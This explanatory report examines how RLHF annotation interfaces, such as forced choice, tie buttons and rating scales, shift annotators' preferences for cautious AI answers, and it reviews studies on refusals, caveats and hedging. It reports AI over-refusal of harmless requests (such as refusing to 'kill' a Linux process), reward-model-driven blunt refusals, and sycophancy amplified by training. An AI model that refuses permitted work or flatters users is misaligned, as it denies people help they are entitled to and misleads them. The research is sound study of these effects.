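# How pairwise comparison interfaces affect annotators' preference for cautious answers

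## How does a choice between two answers become a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their output. Developers of chat assistants use it for qualities that no one can write as a formula, such as tone, clarity or good sense. In the usual task, called a pairwise comparison, an annotator (someone the developer pays or invites to judge answers) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

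The picks may depend on how the task is presented as well as on the answers. Survey researchers expect the wording of a question and the list of permitted replies to affect what people say, and a comparison screen has both. The format may favour cautious answers, which lower the risk of harm or error by refusing, referring the user elsewhere, adding caveats, hedging or avoiding a commitment. It may also favour less cautious answers, or have no effect on caution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists interface design, culture, expertise and fatigue among the things that human judgements vary with. It also notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in a safety-critical domain and dislike one in casual conversation.

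### From a click to a score

Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine?" Answer A says that one ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults. Answer B gives the same advice and adds a warning about stomach ulcers and kidney disease. The annotator clicks B, and the developer stores the prompt with B marked as chosen and A as rejected.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The click about ibuprofen is one of the comparisons collected in the second step.

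The choice enters the training data as a record of which answer the annotator picked, but not why. The annotator may have found B much better, thought both answers fine and clicked B to move on, or guessed that the developer wanted warnings. All of these leave the same entry. Some projects ask how much better the chosen answer is, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary signal before training. "Chosen" also means only better than the other answer on the screen, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

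The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Developers fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Turned round, the formula becomes

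logit P(A beats B) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = rA − rB

The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer wins. On this scale, a preference is the difference between two answers' scores, so the scale is convenient for what follows.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a loss, −ln P(chosen beats rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair, the average loss is smallest when the score gap gives the more popular answer a 60% probability of winning. The fitted model therefore reproduces how often annotators chose each answer, regardless of why they chose it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what ends up in the reward model's single score: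 helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's psychology and the interface.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty from each score. The penalty grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those it started with, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. No annotator needs to see these answers. If annotators chose answers with warnings often enough in the comparisons, the reward model can give an answer a higher score for including a warning, even on subjects that no comparison covered.

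Developers now train assistants on more than human comparisons. They also use judgements by other AI models and, in mathematics and code, automatic checks of correctness. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. There is usually no automatic check for how much an answer should warn or hedge, so developers have to rely on someone's preference.

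### The parts of the screen

Few studies have examined how people respond to different comparison screens, which is why Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science". In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) sort designs by how many items a person judges at once and whether the person gives each item a value or only ranks it against others. They wrote the paper in 2022, and in a 2026 note the first author argues that measuring preferences is an interface problem before it is a modelling problem. As part of their case, they say the usual models assume completeness, meaning that a person always has a preference to report. A screen builds in that assumption unless it has an "I don't know" button.

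Two recent studies give a sense of current practice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns how assistants should use what they remember about a user, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) concerns advertising inside answers. Neither is about caution, but between them their designs show most of the parts that can vary:

- The wording of the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. Another project could ask which answer is more helpful, or which is safer.
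- The response options. *LLMAdBench* offered A, B or a tie. A forced choice offers no tie, "unsure" or skip.
- The strength scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used five points with "about the same" in the middle, while Anthropic's 2022 screen had eight points and so no middle.
- The order of the answers, which *LLMAdBench* randomised.
- The instructions. Those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* stressed overall preference and took care not to present more personalisation as desirable. Commercial instructions can be long documents full of corner cases.
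- The pay, including whether annotators earn by the task or by the hour.
- The checks. Both studies used attention checks, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* threw out 151 of 972 judgements for failed checks, incomplete answers or other abnormal behaviour.

Here, "screen" and "interface" also cover pay and checks, which aren't literally on the screen but are part of the task as the annotator experiences it.

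These parts can affect individual choices because those choices are often inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, whereas random choices would have agreed half the time. The researchers considered the "slightly better" judgements too inconsistent to use and tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, and inconsistency alone doesn't favour either kind of answer, but it does suggest that a small influence could change the choice on many pairs.

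### Five forms of caution

"Cautious" covers several kinds of answer that annotators may treat differently. The ibuprofen question, for example, has a direct answer and at least five cautious ones.

| Form | Answer to "Can I take ibuprofen after two glasses of wine?" | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct answer) | Yes, one ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults. | 10 |
| Refusal | I can't give advice about medicines. | 6 |
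| Referral | Please ask a pharmacist or call a medical advice line. | 10 |
| Safety caveat | Yes, one ordinary dose is fine for most healthy adults, but take it with food, and avoid it if you have had a stomach ulcer or kidney disease. | 28 |
| Expressed uncertainty | Probably, though I am not certain that it is safe after two glasses. | 13 |
| Non-committal balance | Some people avoid mixing the two and others do it without trouble, so it depends on your circumstances. | 18 |

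A caveated answer adds a caveat to everything in the direct answer, while a refusal gives the user nothing. An annotator could easily reward caveats and punish refusals, so a finding about refusals is weak evidence about caveats.

Developers make similar distinctions in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists refusing reasonable requests, giving wishy-washy answers, adding needless warnings and quietly watering down a task as separate faults. It also requires the model always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, so a referral can be the right answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns different forms of caution to different dangers. Expressing uncertainty limits the damage from the model's own errors, while refusal or a "safe completion" is for certain harmful instructions.

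The forms of caution also appear separately in what models write. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models word their refusals, found that about 90% were explicit and that none of the models softened them with a hedge. Refusing and sounding unsure therefore need to be counted separately. Researchers also classify cautious answers in different ways. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts answers into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Its "partial compliance" means a deliberately vague or incomplete answer. This category overlaps with non-committal balance but can also include an answer that only leaves out the risky part.

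Length is a separate property from all of these. In the table, the refusal is the shortest answer, the direct answer is longer, and the caveat is the longest. Annotators who merely liked long answers would pick the caveat over the direct answer and the direct answer over the refusal, even if they had no view on caution. A study would find that these annotators prefer caution if it counted only caveats, and that they prefer less caution if it counted only refusals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for longer answers as a separate source of error, with evaluation that controls for length as the remedy.

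### Interface bias as a shift in log-odds

Interface bias is a systematic change in the labels that the task's format causes when the answers and the annotators stay the same. For caution it can be a single number. Take pairs with one cautious and one direct answer, show them to comparable groups of annotators on two screens, and compute

b = logit P(cautious answer wins on the new screen) − logit P(cautious answer wins on the old screen)

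A positive b means that annotators favour cautious answers more on the new screen than on the screen it is compared with. The value of b is always relative because no way of asking is neutral.

Statisticians have long treated the order of presentation this way. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model that dates back to Davidson and Beaver (1977). In it, the logit of a win equals the difference in scores plus or minus an order effect, also written b, with the sign depending on which answer appears first. *DIAL* estimates the effect for AI judges, not people, but the same algebra applies to other features of a screen.

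Now suppose that the direct answer and the caveat are equally good, so that an undistorted comparison would come out at 50%. On the screen in use, the cautious answer wins 60% of the time. Then

b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the interface's effect, so it can reproduce a 60% win rate only by scoring the cautious answer 0.41 higher, and that 0.41 then counts as quality. The same effect, b, also distorts the scores when the cautious answer loses. If that answer is worse and would otherwise win 38% of the time, b raises its win rate to about 48%, and the reward model underestimates the difference in quality between the two answers.

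Collecting more data on the same screen cannot correct a bias towards caution. Developers can correct for an order effect by showing the same pair in both orders, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the effect without changing their scores. But a bias towards caution favours the cautious answer in either position, so it adds the same +b to every comparison between a cautious and a direct answer. Developers therefore can't distinguish b from the merit of caution unless the screen changes.

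Averaging over more labels does not remove a consistent bias either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, though they argue for a different and so far untested cause of bias, the stress that annotators work under. Errors that scatter around a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains and enters the reward. The usual reliability statistics would miss it. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its labels into random halves and found that overall preferences in the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in its two conditions. This is good evidence of a reproducible signal, but a shift common to all annotators would be present in both halves and leave the reliabilities just as high.

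### Where a cautious model can come from

A gap of 0.41 looks harmless, since it corresponds to a 60–40 split. What matters is what training does with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the problem for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In the idealised version of training with a KL penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

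old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training optimises, and is larger when the penalty is weaker. Apply this to the two ibuprofen answers, with a reward gap of 0.41 and the untrained model equally likely to give either. At β = 1 the model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At β = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%. If the cautious answer started at 10%, it reaches 46% at β = 5. Real training only approximates the formula, but the direction is clear enough.

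A simpler way to use a reward model is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in caution, the size of b doesn't matter, because any positive gap in score is enough for a cautious answer to be chosen. A model that writes a cautious answer 10% of the time would return one about 81% of the time when the best of 16 answers is kept.

Training can also make a model less cautious. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to prompts that contained a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made agreement rarer. Optimisation amplifies an existing tilt in the reward rather than creating one, so an interface that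 led annotators to prefer less cautious answers would help to produce a blunter model.

Their analysis also gives a reason to treat the forms of caution separately. Under weak optimisation, the effect of training depends on the average log-odds across mixed pairs, here pairs of a cautious and a direct answer, so one lopsided loss can cancel many narrow wins. If nine cautious drafts each beat the direct answer 60% of the time, and a tenth, a flat refusal, wins only 2% of the time, the average log-odds are just below zero. Training then doesn't make the model more cautious overall, even though most of the cautious drafts usually win.

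A cautious model can therefore have three sources. Annotators may value caution, in which case the model is learning what they want, and changing the screen would only hide that preference. The screen may distort their choices, which is interface bias. Or training may exaggerate a small difference in the labels, whether that difference came from the annotators' values or from the screen. If choices change when only the screen changes, with the same answers and comparable annotators, the screen is distorting them. A preference that persists across very different screens probably belongs to the annotators. If the labels favour caution by 60 to 40 but the finished model is cautious nine times in ten, most of the excess arose during training.

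A finished assistant's behaviour is weak evidence of how annotators' choices shaped it. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). Lambert counts hedging and over-refusal, the refusal of requests that are safe to answer, among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. Yet he considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for those refusals. Developers' guidelines for the data specified the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities, and the hidden instructions that a deployed model receives also contributed to the refusals. Many products also run separate safety filters, which can block a request before the model sees it.

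## Do annotators in fact prefer cautious answers?

Votes and ratings show what annotators want more directly than a finished assistant's behaviour does. In the public datasets, people mark refusals down heavily but react much less to caveats, and they tend to favour a confident answer over an uncertain one. The main exception is requests for help with violence or crime, where crowdworkers for one large dataset preferred a refusal.

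### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) is a public website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 votes from the site on single-turn conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy on held-out answers. The labels separate refusals from disclaimers, which flag a problem but still attempt the task. They also separate ethical reasons, such as possible harm, from technical ones, such as having no access to live data.

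| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of their votes (log-odds of −1.85) and technical refusals won 26% (−1.06). The interface bias of 0.41 in the ibuprofen example is small compared with either.

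Refusals are usually short, and some models refuse more than others, so the raw figures could partly reflect brevity or weak models. Pasch adjusted for length, the model that wrote the answer and features of the competing answer. An ethical refusal was still associated with a 37-point lower chance of winning, and a technical refusal with a 21-point lower one.

Much of users' dislike of refusals is a reaction to over-refusal. About 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as edgy jokes or questions about cheating in a video game. Refusals won 7% of the time on those prompts and 11% on flagged ones. The rate reached 15% for prompts about illegal activity and 17% for hate speech, though the latter figure is based on only 41 refusals. Users were more forgiving when the model had a good reason to refuse, but refusals still lost far more often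 than they won. Longer ethical refusals did better, with a 9-point higher chance of winning for each standard deviation of length, perhaps because they explain themselves or suggest alternatives.

Whereas Pasch chose the categories in advance, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived them from the data in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair. This is a small network that breaks a complicated numerical representation into a few interpretable features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how the win rate changed with it, holding word count constant. They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

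Movva and colleagues found that refusing was associated with a 31-point lower win rate in the LMArena data, the strongest preference they found there. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay was associated with a 14-point lower win rate, so some votes against caution are votes for content that many developers would not want. To test how these votes affect training, they relabelled the harmful examples. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance, so uncorrected arena votes would push a model towards too little caution.

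### AI judges are kinder to ethical refusals

The AI judges that developers also rely on choose ethical refusals more often than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the arena pairs to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, again with ties allowed. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with users.

Part of that gap comes from ties. Users declared a tie in 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal, GPT-4o in 19% and Llama in 15%. The two AI judges also rarely declared ties between normal answers, so they seem to declare few ties in general. Ethical refusals lost 50% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged them and 51% when users did.

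Ties don't account for the whole gap. In comparisons with a winner, users chose the ethical refusal 14% of the time, GPT-4o 38% and Llama 32%. For technical refusals the figures were much closer, at 26%, 31% and 27%. The AI judges were therefore more lenient than users mostly towards refusals on moral or safety grounds. Pasch suspects that safety training made the judges favour such refusals, but the study did not test this. A simpler contributor could be that the arena users wanted the answer they had just asked for, whereas the AI judges had no use for it.

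### Refusals on other screens

Arena voters are unpaid volunteers who choose their own prompts. PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, used paid crowdworkers and a different interface. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. It compared only ratings that the same person gave to answers to the same prompt, and adjusted for the model and the answer's position on the screen.

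Length had the strongest association of any feature. A one-standard-deviation increase in length added 5.56 points, while the same increase in refusal language or "as an AI" disclaimers subtracted 2.14. The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics.

The 2.14-point figure understates how much a typical refusal loses, because refusals also tend to be short and the regression estimates the effect of length separately. An answer that is one standard deviation shorter and contains one standard deviation more refusal language would score 7.70 points lower. That is still modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in the median conversation.

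The experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* had no competing answer on the screen at all. Its 480 US participants, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, rated single answers on 7-point scales. The researchers assigned each request a benign or malicious motive and varied how far the answer complied. The average helpfulness ratings implied by their regression were:

| Answer | Helpfulness (1–7) |
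| --- | --- |
| Full compliance | 5.38 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 |
| Redirection | 2.59 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 |

Participants preferred full compliance whatever the motive. Even when they judged whether an answer was ethically appropriate, the type of answer explained about 22% of the variation in their judgments, and the motive explained less than 0.1%.

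This is weaker evidence of indifference to harm than it sounds. The researchers worded every request neutrally. In one malicious scenario, participants asked about the benefits of a balanced diet to write a misleading advertisement. Refusing that question looks strange whatever the asker intends. Participants were also playing a role, and they rated helpfulness by how well the answer served their assigned motive. The result shows that people dislike refusals of innocuous-looking requests, and most of the arena's ethical refusals were also of this kind.

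The downside of a refusal can be measured without ratings. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used chat logs in which the same model, given nearly identical prompts, sometimes refused and sometimes answered because it generates text partly at random. In 7 of 13 precisely measured combinations of model and log, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

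This is the closest thing here to a causal estimate, but it assumes that no hidden difference between the prompts affected both the refusal and the user's next step. Continuing is also an imperfect sign of approval, because a user who angrily retries a refused request counts as continuing. Kireyev attributes the one large positive estimate, which is statistically unclear, to users like that.

The exception is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. Movva and colleagues found that in this dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. Similarly, Anthropic found in its own work that crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and OpenAI found that a model it had trained on human safety data was overcautious.

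An average win rate for refusals can also hide disagreement about the same pair, since it may combine people who want refusals with people who find them insulting. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists refusals as one of four broad sources of disagreement between annotators, alongside underspecified prompts, response style and annotation errors. In PRISM, too, people differed consistently in how much refusal language affected their ratings, and only length showed larger differences between individuals.

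### Caveats get a much weaker reaction

Before rating any answers, PRISM participants scored how important various qualities were to them. Safety averaged 80.5 out of 100, below helpfulness and factuality but above creativity and the coverage of different viewpoints. Yet one standard deviation more of caution phrases changed an answer's rating by only 0.05 points (standard error 0.16), which rules out an effect anywhere near as large as that of refusal language.

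Poor measurement is a plausible explanation for the gap between what people said they valued and what they rewarded. The safety measure counted phrases, and those counts had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was (a standardised association of −0.01). When Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' perceptions of each model, they found that, across the seven qualities, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. With the text measures, there had been no clear relation. People may well reward answers that seem safe to them, but adding a caveat apparently does little to make an answer seem safer.

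Arena users were slightly less indifferent. Ethical disclaimers, the category closest to safety caveats, won 27% of the time against normal answers. With length and the other features held constant, their chance of winning was 7 points lower. In the raw figures, however, they did about as well as normal answers, with 1.12 wins per loss compared with 1.09 for normal answers. Pasch attributes part of this raw result to comparisons with outright refusals, which make an answer with a caveat look better.

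Holding length constant also leaves out the increase in rating that a caveat brings by making an answer longer. In PRISM, a caveat long enough to add one standard deviation of length would be associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher, with nearly all of the increase due to length.

### Confidence beats uncertainty

The arena data also favour answers that sound sure of themselves. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those marks with the human votes. Their measure is

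strength = κ × relevance

Relevance here is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance and here equals 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of agreement. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that people tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

In general arena data, making more confident statements scored +0.10, an avoidant tone −0.07, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty −0.05. Refusing also scored only −0.05, which is consistent with its 8% win rate because refusals are rare. The score, strength, measures how much a trait shapes the dataset as a whole, so even a strong dislike of something rare produces a small number. For example, if the two answers differed in refusal in 10% of pairs, and users chose the refusing answer in a quarter of those, κ would be −0.5 and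 strength −0.05.

Other datasets show a similar pattern. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly was associated with a 14-point lower win rate, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question with a 7-point higher one. So the crowdworkers favoured refusing violent or illegal requests but disliked hesitation in general. On Reddit, where the preferences come from votes on human-written comments, definitive, unqualified answers had an 8-point advantage.

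*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that annotators judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that preference datasets used in training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

A newer experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), compared satisfaction with genuine answers, hallucinations (made-up answers) and refusals, in which the AI said it could not answer. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Seeing refusals did not make participants value genuine answers more.

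Some of this penalty may be reasonable. An answer that admits ignorance often contains less information. The HH-RLHF feature also combines uncertainty with deflection, so it can't distinguish a useful answer containing an honest "probably" from an evasive one. The work by Hosking and colleagues is more troubling because it concerns errors. If confident wording hides mistakes from annotators, they will prefer the confident answer even when they care about accuracy.

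### Balanced and vague answers

In Movva and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, responses that declined to express personal opinions on controversial topics had a 14-point lower win rate, and those that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral had an 8-point lower win rate. Win rates were 9 points higher for responses with a neutral, formal tone and 11 points higher for those that gave substantive information in reply to a prompt about abortion. These annotators seem to have accepted a model that took no side as long as it was informative.

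Outside politics, people seem not to mind conditional answers. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators choose among four answers from one model. Making a recommendation depend on the person's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants liked deliberately vague "partial compliance" best among the alternatives to full compliance. It lowered helpfulness by 1.42 points, compared with 3.68 for a direct refusal. When the user's motive was benign, participants rated it almost as ethically appropriate as full compliance. These results don't show that participants liked vagueness, since partial compliance still did clearly worse than full compliance, and it did relatively well because the other options gave the user even less.

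The same study scored these kinds of answers with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the non-compliant answers, while several of the models ranked direct refusal highest when the prompt stated a malicious motive. An assistant trained on those scores could give blunt refusals that people like the study's participants would not have chosen. The excess caution would then come from the reward model and its training data.

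### Why the screen cannot take the credit

Sorted by form of caution, the findings vary with the raters and the screen:

| Form of caution | Raters | Screen | Direction | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Arena users | Two answers, tie allowed | Strongly against | Pasch; Movva and colleagues |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | Two answers, tie allowed | Against, but less so | Pasch |
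| Refusal of violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | Two answers | In favour | Movva and colleagues |
| Refusal language | PRISM crowdworkers | Up to four answers, rated 1–100 | Against | Chen and colleagues |
| Refusal | Prolific participants | One answer, 7-point scales | Strongly against | *Let Them Down Easy!* |
| Refusal | Users in chat logs | No rating task | Against in 7 cases, unclear in 6 | Kireyev |
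| Redirection (closest to referral) | Prolific participants | One answer, 7-point scales | Strongly against | *Let Them Down Easy!* |
| Safety caveat | Arena users | Two answers, tie allowed | Mildly against at equal length | Pasch |
| Caution phrases | PRISM crowdworkers | Up to four answers, rated 1–100 | No clear effect | Chen and colleagues |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | Arena users | Two answers, tie allowed | Against | Findeis and colleagues |
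| Uncertainty or deflection | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | Two answers | Against | Movva and colleagues |
| Withholding an opinion | PRISM crowdworkers | Up to four answers, rated 1–100 | Against | Movva and colleagues |
| "It depends on you" | Community Alignment annotators | Four answers | Almost none | Movva and colleagues |
| Vague partial answer | Prolific participants | One answer, 7-point scales | Against, but least of the alternatives | *Let Them Down Easy!* |

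Comparing the entries in the "Screen" column doesn't show whether, for instance, paired answers make people harsher on refusals than ratings from 1 to 100 do, because something else changes whenever the screen does. Arena users wanted an answer to their own question, while the Prolific participants were acting out someone else's motive. The prompts ranged from ordinary curiosity to requests for help with crime. The results also have no common unit, since they include win rates, ratings and the chance of another message.

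The answers that studies show annotators also differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start conversations about their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and these answers differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed mainly in content. Annotators can hardly show whether they like refusals if none of the answers they see is a refusal.

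Preferences also vary widely when the screen stays the same. On the arena's single voting page, the win rate against a normal answer runs from 4% for ethical refusals to 27% for ethical disclaimers. Preferences also differ between groups of raters. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, Findeis and colleagues measured the strength of the preference for more verbose answers at 0.30 and 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. In the arena it was 0.16. The difference between MultiPref and the arena could come from the interface, the prompts, the answers or the people.

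So none of these studies can provide a value for b, the interface bias. A low win rate doesn't show that b is zero or negative, because the interface can be biased towards caution even when users dislike refusals. Suppose the arena's page is biased towards ethical refusals by 0.41. Without that bias, they would win 9% of the votes that aren't ties, instead of 14%.

People's dislike of refusals to ordinary requests probably doesn't come from the interface, because it appears when they compare paired answers, rate answers separately or see a single answer and, less consistently, in logs where nobody was rating anything. An interface would need a very large bias to reverse it. With caveats, where annotators are nearly indifferent, even a small bias can decide which answer wins, so the task format can have the most influence on preferences for mild forms of caution.

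## What happens when annotators must choose but have no preference, and does a tie button help?

An annotator who has no preference between two answers about ibuprofen must still pick one if the interface offers no other option. Many annotators are nearly indifferent about caveats, so these forced choices could determine how often answers with caveats win.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same policy questions at different times. On several issues the first answer hardly predicted the later ones, and he concluded that many people had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Survey researchers now call a response from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to RLHF in *Position*. They note that people without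 an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

An annotator may also lack a preference because they didn't read both answers closely enough to form one. This is a kind of satisficing, a word the psychologist Jon Krosnick used in 1991 for giving an acceptable response with little effort instead of working out the best one. He expected it to be more common when a question is hard and when people are less able or motivated to answer it well. The shortcuts he listed include taking the first acceptable option, choosing at random and saying "don't know", so annotators can use a tie button as a shortcut too.

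In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) identify some pairs in HH-RLHF that are nearly impossible to rank. In one, a user wants help with a running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two answers an average of 0.0027 apart.

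### What a forced choice records

Suppose that a share u of annotators has no preference about a pair. Among the decided annotators, a share p prefers the cautious answer. Among the undecided, a share t clicks it anyway. On a forced choice, the cautious answer then wins with probability

P = (1 − u)p + ut

With u = 0.3, p = 0.5 and t = 0.7, P is 0.35 + 0.21 = 0.56. The annotators who care are evenly split, but the cautious answer still comes out ahead, and a reward model fitted to these labels scores it 0.24 higher. Subtracting p from both sides gives

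P − p = u(t − p)

so the distortion is large when many annotators are undecided and their clicks differ a lot from the choices of the decided.

The value of t depends on how undecided annotators choose. If they click the answer on the left and the interface randomises the order, t is 0.5. If they click the longer answer, t is above 0.5 when the cautious answer adds a safety caveat, but below 0.5 when it is a one-line refusal. If they click the answer that nobody could blame them for choosing, t may be above 0.5 in both cases.

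Random guessing by annotators with no preference changes the scores unless the other annotators are evenly split. Ethical refusals in Pasch's arena data won 8% of their comparisons and tied 41%, for log-odds of −1.85 with the ties excluded. If the site had offered no tie option and the voters who declared a tie had split evenly, refusals would have won 28.5% of the time, for log-odds of −0.92. That is an interface bias of +0.93 relative to an interface where the developer discards ties, and it would arise even if no voter leaned towards caution. The true figure is probably smaller, because some of those ties must have come from pairs in which both models refused. Random clicks pull every win rate towards 50%, so they understate both how unpopular some kinds of caution are and how popular others are.

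### Shoppers who cannot walk away

Consumer researchers have studied forced choice by letting some shoppers decline to buy. In the first of seven studies in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997), 190 students imagined buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop or an electric shaver. They could also put off the decision, either to collect more information or to look for other products. When a second, equally attractive product joined the first, the share who put off choosing rose by 12 percent. How close the products were in overall appeal mattered, but whether they differed in two features or four made no significant difference.

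If the same holds for AI answers, u should be highest on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a small lean can also most easily change the winner. Dhar also found that closeness had much less effect on participants who had first practised trading product features against money, so practice at weighing helpfulness against safety might leave fewer annotators undecided.

Dhar also distinguishes indifference, where a person doesn't care which option they get, from indecision, where they aren't ready to commit. A "tie" button suits indifferent annotators, and an "unsure" button suits undecided ones.

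Simonson proposed in *Choice Based on Reasons* that people who are unsure of their preferences choose whatever they can best justify, which favours a middle option over two extremes. Dhar and Simonson (2003) found in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* that this compromise effect weakened when shoppers could decline to choose, and that an option that was average on all dimensions also lost share. One reading is that people choose either kind of option to avoid a difficult trade-off, and that declining to choose is another way to avoid it.

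The compromise effect itself cannot occur in a pairwise comparison, because with only two answers there is no middle option. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) explains that the effect is a change in a product's appeal that depends on which other products are available, and that a product is in the middle only if there is one on either side of it.

The finding about average options could carry over to pairwise comparisons. According to *Context Effects without Context Attribute Balance as a Reason for Choice* (2005), an all-average option is average relative to a fairly independent anchor outside the set. Annotators can have such an anchor in their sense of how helpful and how safe AI answers usually are, and can see one of two answers as average relative to it.

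The form of a cautious answer determines whether it is the average option. A refusal is extreme because it gives no help and carries almost no risk. A good safety caveat is strong on both helpfulness and safety and weak only on brevity. Balanced, non-committal answers and vague partial answers are closest to average, since they are middling on both helpfulness and safety. Dhar and Simonson's result therefore suggests that a forced choice helps vague answers more than refusals, but their participants were choosing products.

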